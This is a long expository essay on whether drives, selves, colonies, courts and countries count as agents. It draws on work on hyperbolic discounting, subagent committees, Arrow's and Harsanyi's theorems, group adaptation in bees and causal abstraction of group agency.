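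Predicting when a particular person will switch has proved harder. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, asked people how they valued a hypothetical £820 and £1,000 at delays of up to two years. They fitted hyperbolic and exponential curves to each person's answers, and used the curves to write pairs of questions between which that person should switch. Most of the 107 people they analysed chose the smaller reward both times. When the wait for the larger reward was shorter, most people chose the larger reward both times, as the curves predicted, so their reversals may lie at waits between the two lengths. The delays in the paired questions averaged 54 months, compared with about four in the original questions, and people may discount such long delays more than the curves implied.

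Glautier and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kable and Glimcher, who added sixty days to both delays. Where the hyperbolic curve predicted a reversal, most people didn't change their choice, and those who did were as likely to move in the wrong direction as the right one.

Some of the evidence for hyperbolic curves may come from bad arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value payments that involved no delay but shrank repeatedly, such as $50 shrunk by 4% twelve times, which is worth $30.64. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, the same pattern as in hyperbolic discounting. Their answers had a correlation of 0.34 with their choices about real delays. But Enke and colleagues find that these mistakes don't affect experiments that add the same delay to both rewards, so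 they are a stronger objection to the measured curves than to the preference reversals.

Someone whose choice reverses when both rewards are delayed hasn't always changed his mind. Suppose a man needs 50 today for his rent. He takes 50 now over 100 in three days, but prefers 100 in thirteen days to 50 in ten, and on the tenth day he still prefers to wait for the 100. His answers on the first day violate what economists call stationarity, because adding the same delay to both rewards changes his choice. They don't violate time consistency, which requires only that his ranking of two rewards on fixed dates stay the same as those dates approach. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, but stationarity has none.

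An experimenter has to ask about the same dates twice to find out whether people change their minds. Yoram Halevy did this in *Time Consistency* (2015). At least half of his participants were time consistent, though a quarter of these, like the man with the rent, violated stationarity. About half of those who changed their minds had stationary preferences. Questions asked on a single day would therefore have misclassified many people, both consistent and inconsistent.

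*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) used work instead of money. Participants divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was about to start. The immediate option was far more tempting when the consequence of choosing it was certain. This suggests that certainty affects when people give in, which a curve based only on amounts and delays leaves out.

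### Three models of the same drinker

Suppose a woman values a drink at 50 and a clear head the next day at 80, and discounts both by the formula above. When the drink is in front of her, the clear head is worth only 40, so she drinks. Ten days earlier, the drink was worth 4.5 and the clear head 6.7, so she preferred to stay sober. Her preference switches 16 hours before the drink.

If we model her as one agent with changing preferences, what she does depends on whether she expects the change. If she doesn't, she will plan to stay sober but end up drinking. If she does, she will try to bind herself, perhaps by giving a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, and she will have to do it before the last 16 hours. Ten days ahead, she would accept such an arrangement even if its inconvenience reduced the value of her clear head from 80 to 55. Once the drink is in front of her, though, she has no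 reason in this model to refuse it.

Ainslie treats a person as a series of selves, each of which prefers whatever has the highest discounted value at that moment. Each self can also predict what later selves will do, and may take its own choice as evidence of what they will choose. The next table shows how the woman values her choices on five evenings when the first evening's drink is in front of her.

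| | Tonight | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 10 | 114.2 |
| Stay sober | 40 | 26.7 | 20 | 16 | 13.3 | 116 |

She drinks if tonight's choice affects only tonight, but stays sober if she thinks she will repeat it on the next four evenings. An exponential discounter would gain nothing by grouping the evenings like this, because whichever option was better tonight would be better on every other evening too.

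Tonight's self would most like to drink now and have the later selves stay sober, which is worth 126. Ainslie compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The woman cooperates if she sees tonight as a test case, since a lapse would give her reason to expect more lapses. Ainslie thinks people experience this extra motivation as willpower. If he is right, we would expect her to look for excuses that don't set a precedent, such as a birthday.

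Ainslie points out in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012) that this bargaining requires neither a separate faculty of will nor parts of the brain with incompatible goals. He also concedes that it doesn't let anyone predict a unique preference from a person's incentives. The same woman with the same rewards will drink if she expects to drink tomorrow anyway, and may stay sober if she thinks tonight will set the pattern. A researcher who looks only at whether she drank can make the theory fit either result. A proper test would have to keep the rewards the same, change what people believe about the link between tonight and later evenings, and see whether they drink less.

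In the third model, the desire for a drink and the desire for a clear head are both active all the time. The model's predictions depend on how the two combine. If the woman adds them up, she is a single agent with two considerations. If each drive can block a change, the desire for a drink may stop her from giving away the key even ten days ahead. If the sight of a bottle strengthens that desire, she is most likely to give away the key when no bottle is in view, however many days remain.

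| Model | When she binds herself | Whether she can refuse without binding herself |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with changing preferences | Before the switch, if she foresees it | No |
| Successive selves | Before the switch, if she doesn't trust her later selves | Yes, if she treats tonight as a precedent |
| Drives with vetoes | Only if no drive objects | Yes, if staying sober is the existing plan and the other drive blocks a change |

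Self-binding alone is poor evidence for several selves, because a single agent who expects her preferences to change will do it too. Enke and colleagues also mention research in which noise or confusion made people appear to want commitments.

A single-agent model is enough if her ranking of the same dated options doesn't change as the dates approach, or if it changes for a reason a researcher can measure separately, like the rent. It may also be enough to predict her behaviour in a particular setting, even if her preferences reverse. A shop predicting how much wine she will buy on a Friday evening can put her Friday preferences into one utility function. The other models are worth using when they predict something this one doesn't, such as a refusal that depends on precedent.

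### Two drives with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, examines drives that can block a change. Suppose a woman has a drive for adventure and another for security, which rate three jobs as follows.

| Job | Adventure | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 5 | 5 |
| Ship | 8 | 3 |
| Better ship | 8.5 | 3.5 |

She changes jobs only if neither drive rates the new one lower. She will move from the ship to the better ship, because both drives rate it higher. But she won't leave the library for either ship, because security would fall, and she won't leave either ship for the library, because adventure would fall.

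She isn't indifferent between the library and the ship, because she won't leave the library even for the better ship. Like the student who couldn't rank law against music, she has incomplete preferences. No utility function can represent the missing rankings as ties, because it would have to give the library the same number as both ships, and the ships need different numbers because she prefers one to the other.

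Her incomplete preferences needn't cost her money. Every change she accepts raises at least one rating and lowers neither, so no money pump can lead her through a series of changes back to where she started but with less money.

Wentworth's example is a committee of two ordering a pizza, one of whom wants pepperoni and the other mushrooms. They both agree to add a missing topping but never to replace one topping with the other. He argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle. For a finite set of options, we can build one by listing all the complete rankings that agree with the known preferences, and giving each ranking to one member. The pizza requires two:

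- plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both (from worst to best)
- plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both.

The members disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom, so requiring unanimity reproduces the original preferences exactly. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension. One member's ranking, used alone as a utility function, would fit every preference the committee has, but would also predict a swap between pepperoni and mushroom that the committee always refuses.

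Wentworth applies the same idea to choices that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. Financial markets have a hidden state of this kind, the distribution of wealth among traders. The same prices can occur with different distributions, and each distribution leads to different trades later.

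He suggests that human behaviour, which also seems to depend heavily on history, is roughly what a committee of utility-maximisers would choose. But splitting options in this way can make almost any behaviour look consistent, just as giving tea a different name depending on the alternative does. An economist can check who owns what in a market, whereas the claim about a person is only as strong as the evidence for the hidden state.

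Literal unanimity also seems too strict, since people often do things that part of them opposes. One reader of the post suggests counting only the drives strong enough to block a particular decision. This is plausible, but a researcher would need to measure each drive's strength before seeing the decision. Otherwise, the researcher could classify any drive that lost as too weak to count.

### Whether the drives would make a deal

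Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee loses anything. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit the argument to Nate Soares, who gives his side of the dispute in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

Suppose the woman works on the ship and the library offers her a job. If she took it, the better ship would later offer her one too. Her drive for adventure blocks the move to the library, so she stays on the ship. Both drives would have preferred her to reach the better ship by way of the library. They could arrange this if adventure agreed not to block the move to the library and security agreed not to block the move to the better ship.

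The deal may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose she gets only one offer. A third of the time, she is on the ship and the offer comes from the library. Two thirds of the time, she is at the library and the offer comes from the better ship.

| Arrangement | Where she ends up | Average for adventure | Average for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | Library 2/3, ship 1/3 | 6.00 | 4.33 |
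| Both give up their vetoes | Library 1/3, better ship 2/3 | 7.33 | 4.00 |
| Adventure gives up its veto, and a coin toss decides whether security does | Library 2/3, better ship 1/3 | 6.17 | 4.50 |

Security loses if both drives simply give up their vetoes. With the coin toss, she spends as much time at the library as before, but whenever she would have been on the worse ship, she is on the better one, so both drives gain. Wentworth and Lorell's general argument works the same way. If a system ranks two options but can't compare a third with either, it can add the missing preferences at random, with probabilities that keep the third option as frequent as before. The only effect is to replace the worse of the two ranked options with the better one some of the time.

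The woman ends up with a single utility function whichever way the coin lands. If security gives up its veto, she ranks the better ship above the library and the library above the ship. If security keeps its veto, she still prefers the library to the ship, and we can treat the library and the better ship as tied. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect groups of utility-maximisers to contract with each other until each group acts as a single utility-maximiser. They add that if real markets don't already do this, somebody could make money by arranging the contracts.

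This argument is a sketch, not a full proof, and it has several acknowledged problems. The drives ignore the future when they veto an offer but consider it when they make the contract. This would make sense if something else, such as natural selection, had set the preferences beforehand. Drives that expect different offers might disagree about the odds of the coin toss, although they could then bet against each other. The drives might also fail to reach a bargain.

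Two more problems arise if the parties are parts of a person. The gain is an average over many offers, but a choice such as whether to have a child may come only once, and the drive that loses the coin toss gets nothing in return. It is also unclear what would make the drives keep to the contract, since they cannot go to court as traders can. Ainslie's bargains hold only because a lapse tonight makes later lapses more likely, which works better for a rule about drinking than for a coin toss about one job.

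### Whether incomplete preferences have to cost anything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he criticises the claim, common in writing about AI safety, that mathematical theorems show any agent risks ending up with something worse than it could have had if it doesn't maximise expected utility.

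The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions, including completeness. It doesn't show that violating those conditions leads to losses. The complete class theorem does concern choices that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness. To show that incompleteness leads to losses, someone therefore has to describe a series of offers that exploits it and defend assumptions about how the agent would respond. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to do this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he argues that rationality requires completeness.

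In our example, the offers would take the woman from the better ship to the library and then to the ordinary ship. Under Wentworth's veto rule, she would refuse the first move. Thornley would have her follow the same rule as the student and refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She can then take the library job, but will refuse the ordinary ship.

Thornley argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that she knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. The policy could only do so if it made her reject an option for being worse than one she had already turned down, when everything else available was worse still. By transitivity, everything available would then be worse than the option she had turned down. She would have foreseen this and not turned that option down.

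Wentworth and Lorell's example goes in the other direction, from the ship to the library and then to the better ship. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replies that they considered only an agent that looks no further than the current offer. If the woman knows that the better ship will make an offer, she can accept the library job to get that offer, without any contract. If she doesn't know, she misses an opportunity, but so does someone who fails to buy a winning lottery ticket, and neither has learned anything that would change their preferences.

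Thornley accepts that when an agent can't look ahead, natural selection or a designer can help it by completing its preferences, but only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose the woman has to choose between the library and the ship. Half the time, choosing the ship would lead to an offer from a better library, and half the time, choosing the library would lead to an offer from the better ship. If she always chooses the library, she misses the better library half the time, and if she always chooses the ship, she misses the better ship just as often. Choosing at random does no better or worse, so a designer who wanted her to miss fewer improvements would have no reason to give her a fixed preference.

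Critics of Thornley's policy say that it gradually completes the person's preferences, since each option she turns down rules out others later. They are partly right, because once she has left the better ship for the library, she will treat the library as better than the ordinary ship. But if she had started at the library, she would still have no preference between the two. A utility function over jobs can't represent this dependence on where she started. One over whole careers might, but it would require describing the options much more finely.

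A person's competing drives may have a reason to merge into one utility-maximiser if they can't look ahead, face offers that follow a known pattern, and can enforce a deal. No general argument shows that they must merge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still lists Wentworth's original post among the works that question whether a single utility function describes human preferences well.

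### Evidence that a drive is an agent

The woman's choice of jobs can't show whether there are two agents inside her. A single planner who scored each job for adventure and security, and refused any change that lowered either score, would make the same choices. Wentworth's method produces a committee for any finite set of preferences without a cycle, whatever their cause. For example, someone may fail to rank two jobs simply because she doesn't know enough about them.

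Hunger often looks like one input to a person's planning. Food becomes more valuable to her as her stomach empties, and she finds it using the same memory and planning that she uses for everything else. Saying that her hunger has beliefs about where the kitchen is adds nothing to this explanation. A reader of *Why Subagents?* applies Dennett's standard and says that subagents are agents only so far as it makes sense to take the intentional stance towards them. To meet that standard, the modeller would have to find behaviour that can be predicted by treating the parts as agents but not by treating the person as a single planner with several considerations.

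To test whether a drive within a person can be treated as an agent, we can start by changing the consequences of the behaviour, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse and the cheese. Suppose a man who has sincerely resolved to stop drinking keeps finding errands that take him past a particular bar. If the bar closes and his route stays the same, the errands were probably a habit. If he starts finding errands near a different bar, something in him is adapting in order to get a drink. But that could still be the whole man rather than a separate drive, with his desire for a drink sometimes stronger than his resolution.

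A drive would be better evidence of a separate agent if it used different information from the rest of him, or pursued its goal while he was pursuing the opposite one. For example, he might steer towards the new bar while planning his day to avoid it, and be unable to say why he chose that route. Experimenters would have to rule out lying and forgetting, and show that the steering changed when it became more or less likely to get him a drink.

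Wentworth imagines settling the matter with a complete map of a person's brain, though no such map exists. He would bet on finding several separate optimisers that negotiate with each other, each approximately maximising a different utility function, but he doubts that this picture is complete. Ainslie's theory would not be refuted if Wentworth lost that bet, because the selves it describes share one brain and one set of memories and differ only in when they choose.

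## Deciding when a collection counts as one agent

A person with several competing drives may still act as one agent, and so may a bee colony, a court or a country. We can test this in at least four ways:

- Do the parts have the same interests?
- Are the choices they make together consistent?
- Does treating them as one agent predict what they will do?
- Is each part better off in the collection than on its own?

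A collection can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a country under a dictator may choose very consistently even though most of its people would be better off without him.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha's test is unity of purpose. As Wilson quotes him, an organism has this if its traits "have evolved because of their contributions to a single overall goal", namely its fitness. If they serve different goals, Okasha thinks treating the organism as an agent makes its traits harder to understand.

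Okasha gives the example of a plant whose mitochondria, the parts of its cells that release energy, carry genes that stop it making pollen. Suppose the plant uses the saved resources to make 20% more seeds. Offspring usually inherit mitochondria only through the seed parent, so the mitochondrial genes leave 20% more copies. Genes in the cell nucleus normally leave half their copies through pollen. They lose that half and leave 20% more copies through seeds, so their total falls to 60% of what it was. Okasha concludes that male sterility is a goal of the mitochondrial genes and can't be a goal of the plant.

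Wilson thinks the definition is too strict if taken literally, because driving and imprinted genes are common enough that few organisms would meet it. Okasha allows some disunity, but that makes unity of purpose a matter of degree, and makes it less clear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent. Wilson points out that we could still describe the plant as an agent that tolerates male sterility.

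That description fits the facts, but a biologist can't use it to predict anything else. If the mitochondrial genes are the ones that benefit, genes that restore pollen should tend to be in the nucleus, and botanists have found many such genes there. A biologist can therefore treat the genes as the agents when that lets them predict something they couldn't predict from the organism's goal.

### Group selection without a group agent

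Okasha accepts a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism, a group so united that it is like a single organism. Selection that favours some groups over others isn't enough.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals. Each animal has two offspring if nobody helps. A helper has one fewer offspring, but adds five to the group's total, shared equally among all its members.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
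|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers in the first generation | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per helper | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Helpers in the next generation | 77% | 14% | 55% |

Helpers become rarer in each group but more common overall, because the group with more helpers grows faster. This is group selection, but neither group behaves like an agent trying to have as many offspring as possible. If one did, all its members would help, and each would have six offspring.

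In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen distinguish group selection, which is a change in gene frequencies, from group adaptation, which requires the group to behave as if it were maximising its fitness. They take Grafen's method for linking selection to a maximising organism and apply it to groups. They find that selection between groups can lead to group adaptation only in special circumstances. According to *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, these circumstances occur in clonal groups and, to a lesser extent, in groups that repress reproductive competition between members.

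Hamilton's rule explains why a group of clones counts as one agent. Their relatedness is 1, so helping spreads whenever the recipient gains more offspring than the helper loses, which is exactly when helping raises the group's total. Repressing competition within a group can have the same effect when its members aren't clones. If a fair lottery decided whose offspring survived, a member could improve its prospects only by increasing the group's total number of offspring.

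The cells of an animal's body are nearly clones, and other genes often suppress selfish genetic elements, so the body comes close to meeting both conditions. Gardner requires only that selection within the group be absent or negligible.

These earlier proofs also assumed that all members of a group belong to the same class, but the best-known candidates for superorganisms are insect colonies with queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the theory to colonies in which queens and workers depend on each other.

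### How honeybees police each other

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Even so, nearly all of a colony's males are the queen's sons, because workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

The explanation depends on relatedness. A female bee has a mother and a father, but a male develops from an unfertilised egg and has no father. A worker's relatedness to the males that the colony might raise is:

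| Male | Relatedness to the worker |
|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.5 |
| Son of a full sister | 0.375 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 |
| Son of a half-sister with a different father | 0.125 |

If the queen mated with only one male, all the workers would be full sisters. Each would then be more closely related to another worker's sons (0.375) than to the queen's (0.25). But a honeybee queen mates with many males. If she mates with ten, and each fathers a tenth of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

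0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.15.

A worker who eats another worker's egg and makes room for one of the queen's eggs replaces a male related to her by 0.15 with one related by 0.25. Selection can favour this even if the colony raises no more young. If the queen's mates father equal numbers of her daughters, workers are on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons when she has more than two mates.

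Each worker would still do best if the others raised her sons. Suppose she lays an egg that replaces one of the queen's male eggs. If the two are equally likely to survive, she gains, because her relatedness is 0.5 to a son and 0.25 to a brother. If other workers eat so many worker-laid eggs that hers is less than half as likely to survive as the queen's, she does better not to lay. Policing can therefore stop most workers from laying, although it doesn't make them more closely related.

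Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing can't be a group adaptation, even though it makes a colony more united. Policing is useful only while members' interests conflict, and a colony with such conflict doesn't yet meet their conditions for being an agent. We can use the numbers above to explain policing as an adaptation of individual workers. Once policing has suppressed the conflict, a biologist has more reason to treat the colony's other traits as serving the colony.

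This unity of purpose can disappear. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and can't replace her, many workers start laying eggs. Okasha gives colonies of the stingless bee genus *Melipona* as an example of groups without unity of purpose. A female larva may leave more descendants as a queen than as a worker, so many more larvae develop into queens than the colony can use.

### The dispute over clonal groups

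Okasha and Gardner disagree about whether every trait of a clonal group can be a group adaptation. Biologists have long distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. Suppose the deer are clones, and each escapes wolves by its own speed without affecting the others' chances. Okasha holds that speed is then an adaptation of the individual deer, not of the herd, because the trait is not social.

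Gardner replies that what is best for one clone is also best for the group. Both descriptions predict the same speed, so he considers both valid. He complains that Okasha misreports him as saying biologists *must* treat every trait of a clonal group as a group adaptation, when he meant only that they may. His own example is a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium. We can describe the cell as maximising its inclusive fitness, or as part of the whole body's response to infection.

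Gardner and Okasha are partly answering different questions. Gardner asks which agents a biologist can use to predict a trait, while Okasha asks what the trait evolved to do. We can approach Okasha's question by asking whether the same trait would evolve if the clones lived alone. Deer living alone would still benefit from speed, so we don't need the herd to explain why they are fast. But a cell that died while killing bacteria would leave no descendants unless it had relatives to protect, so we do need the group to explain the cell's behaviour.

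### Choosing by majority

Parts with different interests may still make consistent choices as a group. Suppose a woman has drives for rest, curiosity and exercise, and each drive ranks three holidays as follows.

| Drive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Curiosity | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Exercise | Mountains | Beach | City |

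If the drives vote on each pair, the beach beats the city, the city beats the mountains, and the mountains beat the beach, each by two votes to one. As with the diner's three moods, the majority's preferences form a cycle although no single drive's preferences do.

Her choice depends on the order of the votes. If the drives first vote between the beach and the city, the beach wins and then loses to the mountains. If they start with the city and the mountains, she ends up at the beach, and if they start with the mountains and the beach, she ends up in the city. Someone who saw only the final choice would draw a different conclusion about her preferences for each order.

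Not every group has cyclic preferences. If three voters each choose one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, their majority preferences form a cycle only 5.6% of the time. Cycles can't occur if an odd number of voters choose among points on a line, such as different amounts to spend, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a similar problem with beliefs. Suppose three judges agree that a man is liable if his contract forbade an action and he did it, but disagree about the facts.

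| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's beliefs are consistent, but most judges believe that the contract forbade the action, most believe that the defendant did it, and most believe that he isn't liable. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that treats all members equally and applies the same rule to every question can avoid such contradictions for every possible set of judgements.

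The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the third from the answers. It will then find the man liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. This gives some support to treating the court as an agent with views of its own, because its verdict differs from the majority's opinion. But if the court voted only on liability, it would reach the opposite verdict, so its view depends on the procedure it uses.

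According to Jørgensen and colleagues, List and Pettit's account of group agency requires a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate the group, and a way of processing both. The members needn't share the group's beliefs or desires.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem is about methods for turning the rankings of a finite number of members into a group ranking of at least three options. It assumes that:

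- the method produces a complete and transitive group ranking, whatever complete and transitive rankings the members have
- if every member prefers A to B, so does the group
- the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each member ranks A against B.

The only methods that satisfy all three conditions are dictatorships, in which one particular member's preferences always become the group's.

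The third condition is the easiest to break. Suppose each of the woman's drives gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, so that each holiday gets three points. If curiosity then starts to prefer the beach to the mountains but still likes the city best, the beach gets four points and the city three. She now ranks the beach above the city, even though no drive has changed how it ranks those two.

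This may not matter much for someone choosing a holiday. Arrow's theorem shows that a collection of consistent members isn't automatically consistent, and that no voting rule can guarantee consistency without violating one of the theorem's other conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out a group without a dictator being an agent, since it may be enough for the group to choose consistently given the preferences its members actually have.

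Another economist, John Harsanyi, reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by using preferences between gambles, which contain more information than simple rankings. He assumed that:

- each member's preferences between gambles fit expected utility
- the group's preferences also fit expected utility
- if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group must also prefer any gamble that at least one member prefers and none opposes, we can make all the weights positive.

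Suppose the woman's drives have these utilities:

| | Beach | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Exercise | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sum with double weight for exercise | 18 | 16 | 25 |

The sum produces a consistent ranking, but which ranking depends on the weights, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify them. The theorem also doesn't show that a real collection will behave this way, because it assumes that the group has expected-utility preferences.

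Harsanyi's second assumption is also open to objection. A mother with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. Expected utility theory never ranks a gamble above both of its possible outcomes, so it allows her preference only if we count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome.

### One model with members and one without

Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour. They use a method called causal abstraction to compare a model that includes every member with a simpler one in which the group is a single agent.

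A set of translation rules links the two models. One rule might translate the votes of a country's citizens into a single national policy. Another translates changes to the citizens, such as a new tax on some of them, into changes to the country's goal. The simple model is a valid abstraction if two routes always lead to the same result:

1. Make a change in the detailed model, work out what happens and translate the outcome.
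2. Translate the change, make it in the simple model and work out what happens there.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims to get reward, but if someone changes which action brings more reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to that action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent maximising reward is a valid abstraction of the pair, assuming the critic predicts as accurately as possible. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the same single-agent model without showing why it was justified.

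A group whose members share a goal may still not count as one agent. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café. Meeting at Rosa's is worth 2 to each, meeting at Joe's is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If each expects the other to go to Joe's, both will go there, and neither can do better by switching alone. A single agent who controlled both friends would always choose Rosa's, so treating the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction in this case.

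The result changes if each friend assumes the other will respond to their choice in the best way. Each then expects the other to follow them to Rosa's, so both go there, and we can model them as one agent. Whether a group counts as an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason as well as what they want.

### When no agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same non-triviality condition to a group as to a single system, so the way the group chooses must respond to at least some change elsewhere.

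They then prove a result, Proposition 16, about when a group can't meet this condition. Suppose that each member follows a fixed rule that never changes, whatever happens to the rest of the system. A row of vending machines is an example. Each machine responds to coins, but it won't change how it responds if people start wanting different drinks. The group formed by such members is not a non-trivial agent if two further conditions hold:

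- every change we can make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one
- the translation never merges different values of the things that directly influence the group's action.

The second condition prevents a false appearance of agency. Suppose an alarm responds to smoke but not to steam, and a simple model describes both as "vapour". If the kitchen was usually full of steam but is now usually full of smoke, the alarm will seem to have become more sensitive to vapour. Its rule has not changed, but the model does not distinguish smoke from steam.

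The proposition holds in only one direction, because members that do adapt may still fail to form an agent, as the two friends show. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the proposition as a first example of a theorem that rules out agency, and say that a fuller theory is still needed.

### Countries as agents

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much pollution to produce. A citizen gained from some pollution at home, but lost from too much of it and from the world's total. In the simulation, the utility of citizen i is

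aᵢq − bᵢq² − dᵢQ²,

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary between citizens.

The researchers then reduced the value of a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute once nobody could gain by voting differently. They compared three ways of voting.

The first was the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. Citizens report their utilities, the country chooses the option with the highest total, and payments make it best for everyone to report honestly. In the usual version, each person pays for the loss that their report causes to others. Suppose Ann would gain 10 from a factory, while Bob would lose 6 and Cid would lose 3. The country builds it because Ann's gain is more than the combined loss of 9, and Ann pays 9. Bob could stop it by claiming a loss of 8, but he would then pay 7 (the 10 Ann misses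 out on minus the 3 Cid is spared) to avoid a loss of 6.

The second was median voting, where the country chooses the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels. The third was random dictatorship, where one randomly chosen citizen from each country decides.

For the simple model, the researchers gave each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 more. The table compares the network's errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes.

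| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, the country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, which is a special case of Harsanyi's weighted sum. Adding functions of the form above gives another function of the same form, so the country model is exactly right and the remaining error comes from the network. Median voting has no such guarantee, but the model still did well.

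Under random dictatorship, the model did worse than the baseline for all five countries. Each person drawn to decide has consistent preferences, but the country's policy changes with each draw, and the model can't predict who will be picked.

### How much the translation explains

These results are weaker evidence for collective agency than they may appear. In the simple model, a country that makes the best choice for itself produces

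q = α/2 − δQ.

α describes how much the country wants to pollute, and δ describes how strongly it cuts its own pollution when the world's total rises. The researchers first estimated δ by changing preferences only in the other countries. They then let the network set α after every change.

For any pollution levels, some α makes this equation true. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the world's total is 20. If a country produces 5, α must be 14, and if it produces 8, α must be 20. A network that can predict how much a country will pollute can therefore choose an α that fits, whether or not the country acts like an agent. The good results show that pollution changed predictably when preferences changed, but they don't show how much the agent model helped.

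The comparison with a baseline that ignores every change doesn't settle this either. A fairer baseline would be a network of the same size that predicts pollution directly. We could also restrict the translation so that a country's α depends only on its own citizens. The agent model would then make a prediction that could easily be false, namely that a change of opinion abroad affects the country only through the world's total, and at a rate fixed by δ.

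For VCG, the proof that the model is exact doesn't depend on the network, so the country counts as an agent whatever the network is. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

### Whether members benefit

A group is less likely to break up if all its members benefit. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to test whether a group is stable. They describe each agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so a higher probability means a stronger preference.

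One way to combine agents is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Another is logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to 1. With two equally weighted agents, this means taking the square root of the product before rescaling. Logarithmic pooling gives each member something like a veto, because an outcome that one member considers impossible is also impossible for the group.

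Suppose two agents give these probabilities to three outcomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Second agent | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Linear pool | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.965 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

To find out whether the first agent benefits, we calculate its expected utility if the outcome follows its own probabilities, and again if the outcome follows the group's. On its own, it expects

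0.96 ln 0.96 + 0.03 ln 0.03 + 0.01 ln 0.01 = −0.190.

With the logarithmic pool, the first agent expects −0.181, which is better, and by symmetry so does the second. With the linear pool, both expect −0.201, which is worse. Logarithmic pooling lowers the probabilities of B and C, which the agents disagree about, and raises the probability of A.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Linear pooling is the same as picking a member at random and using that member's probabilities, so random dictatorship does badly on this test as well as on prediction.

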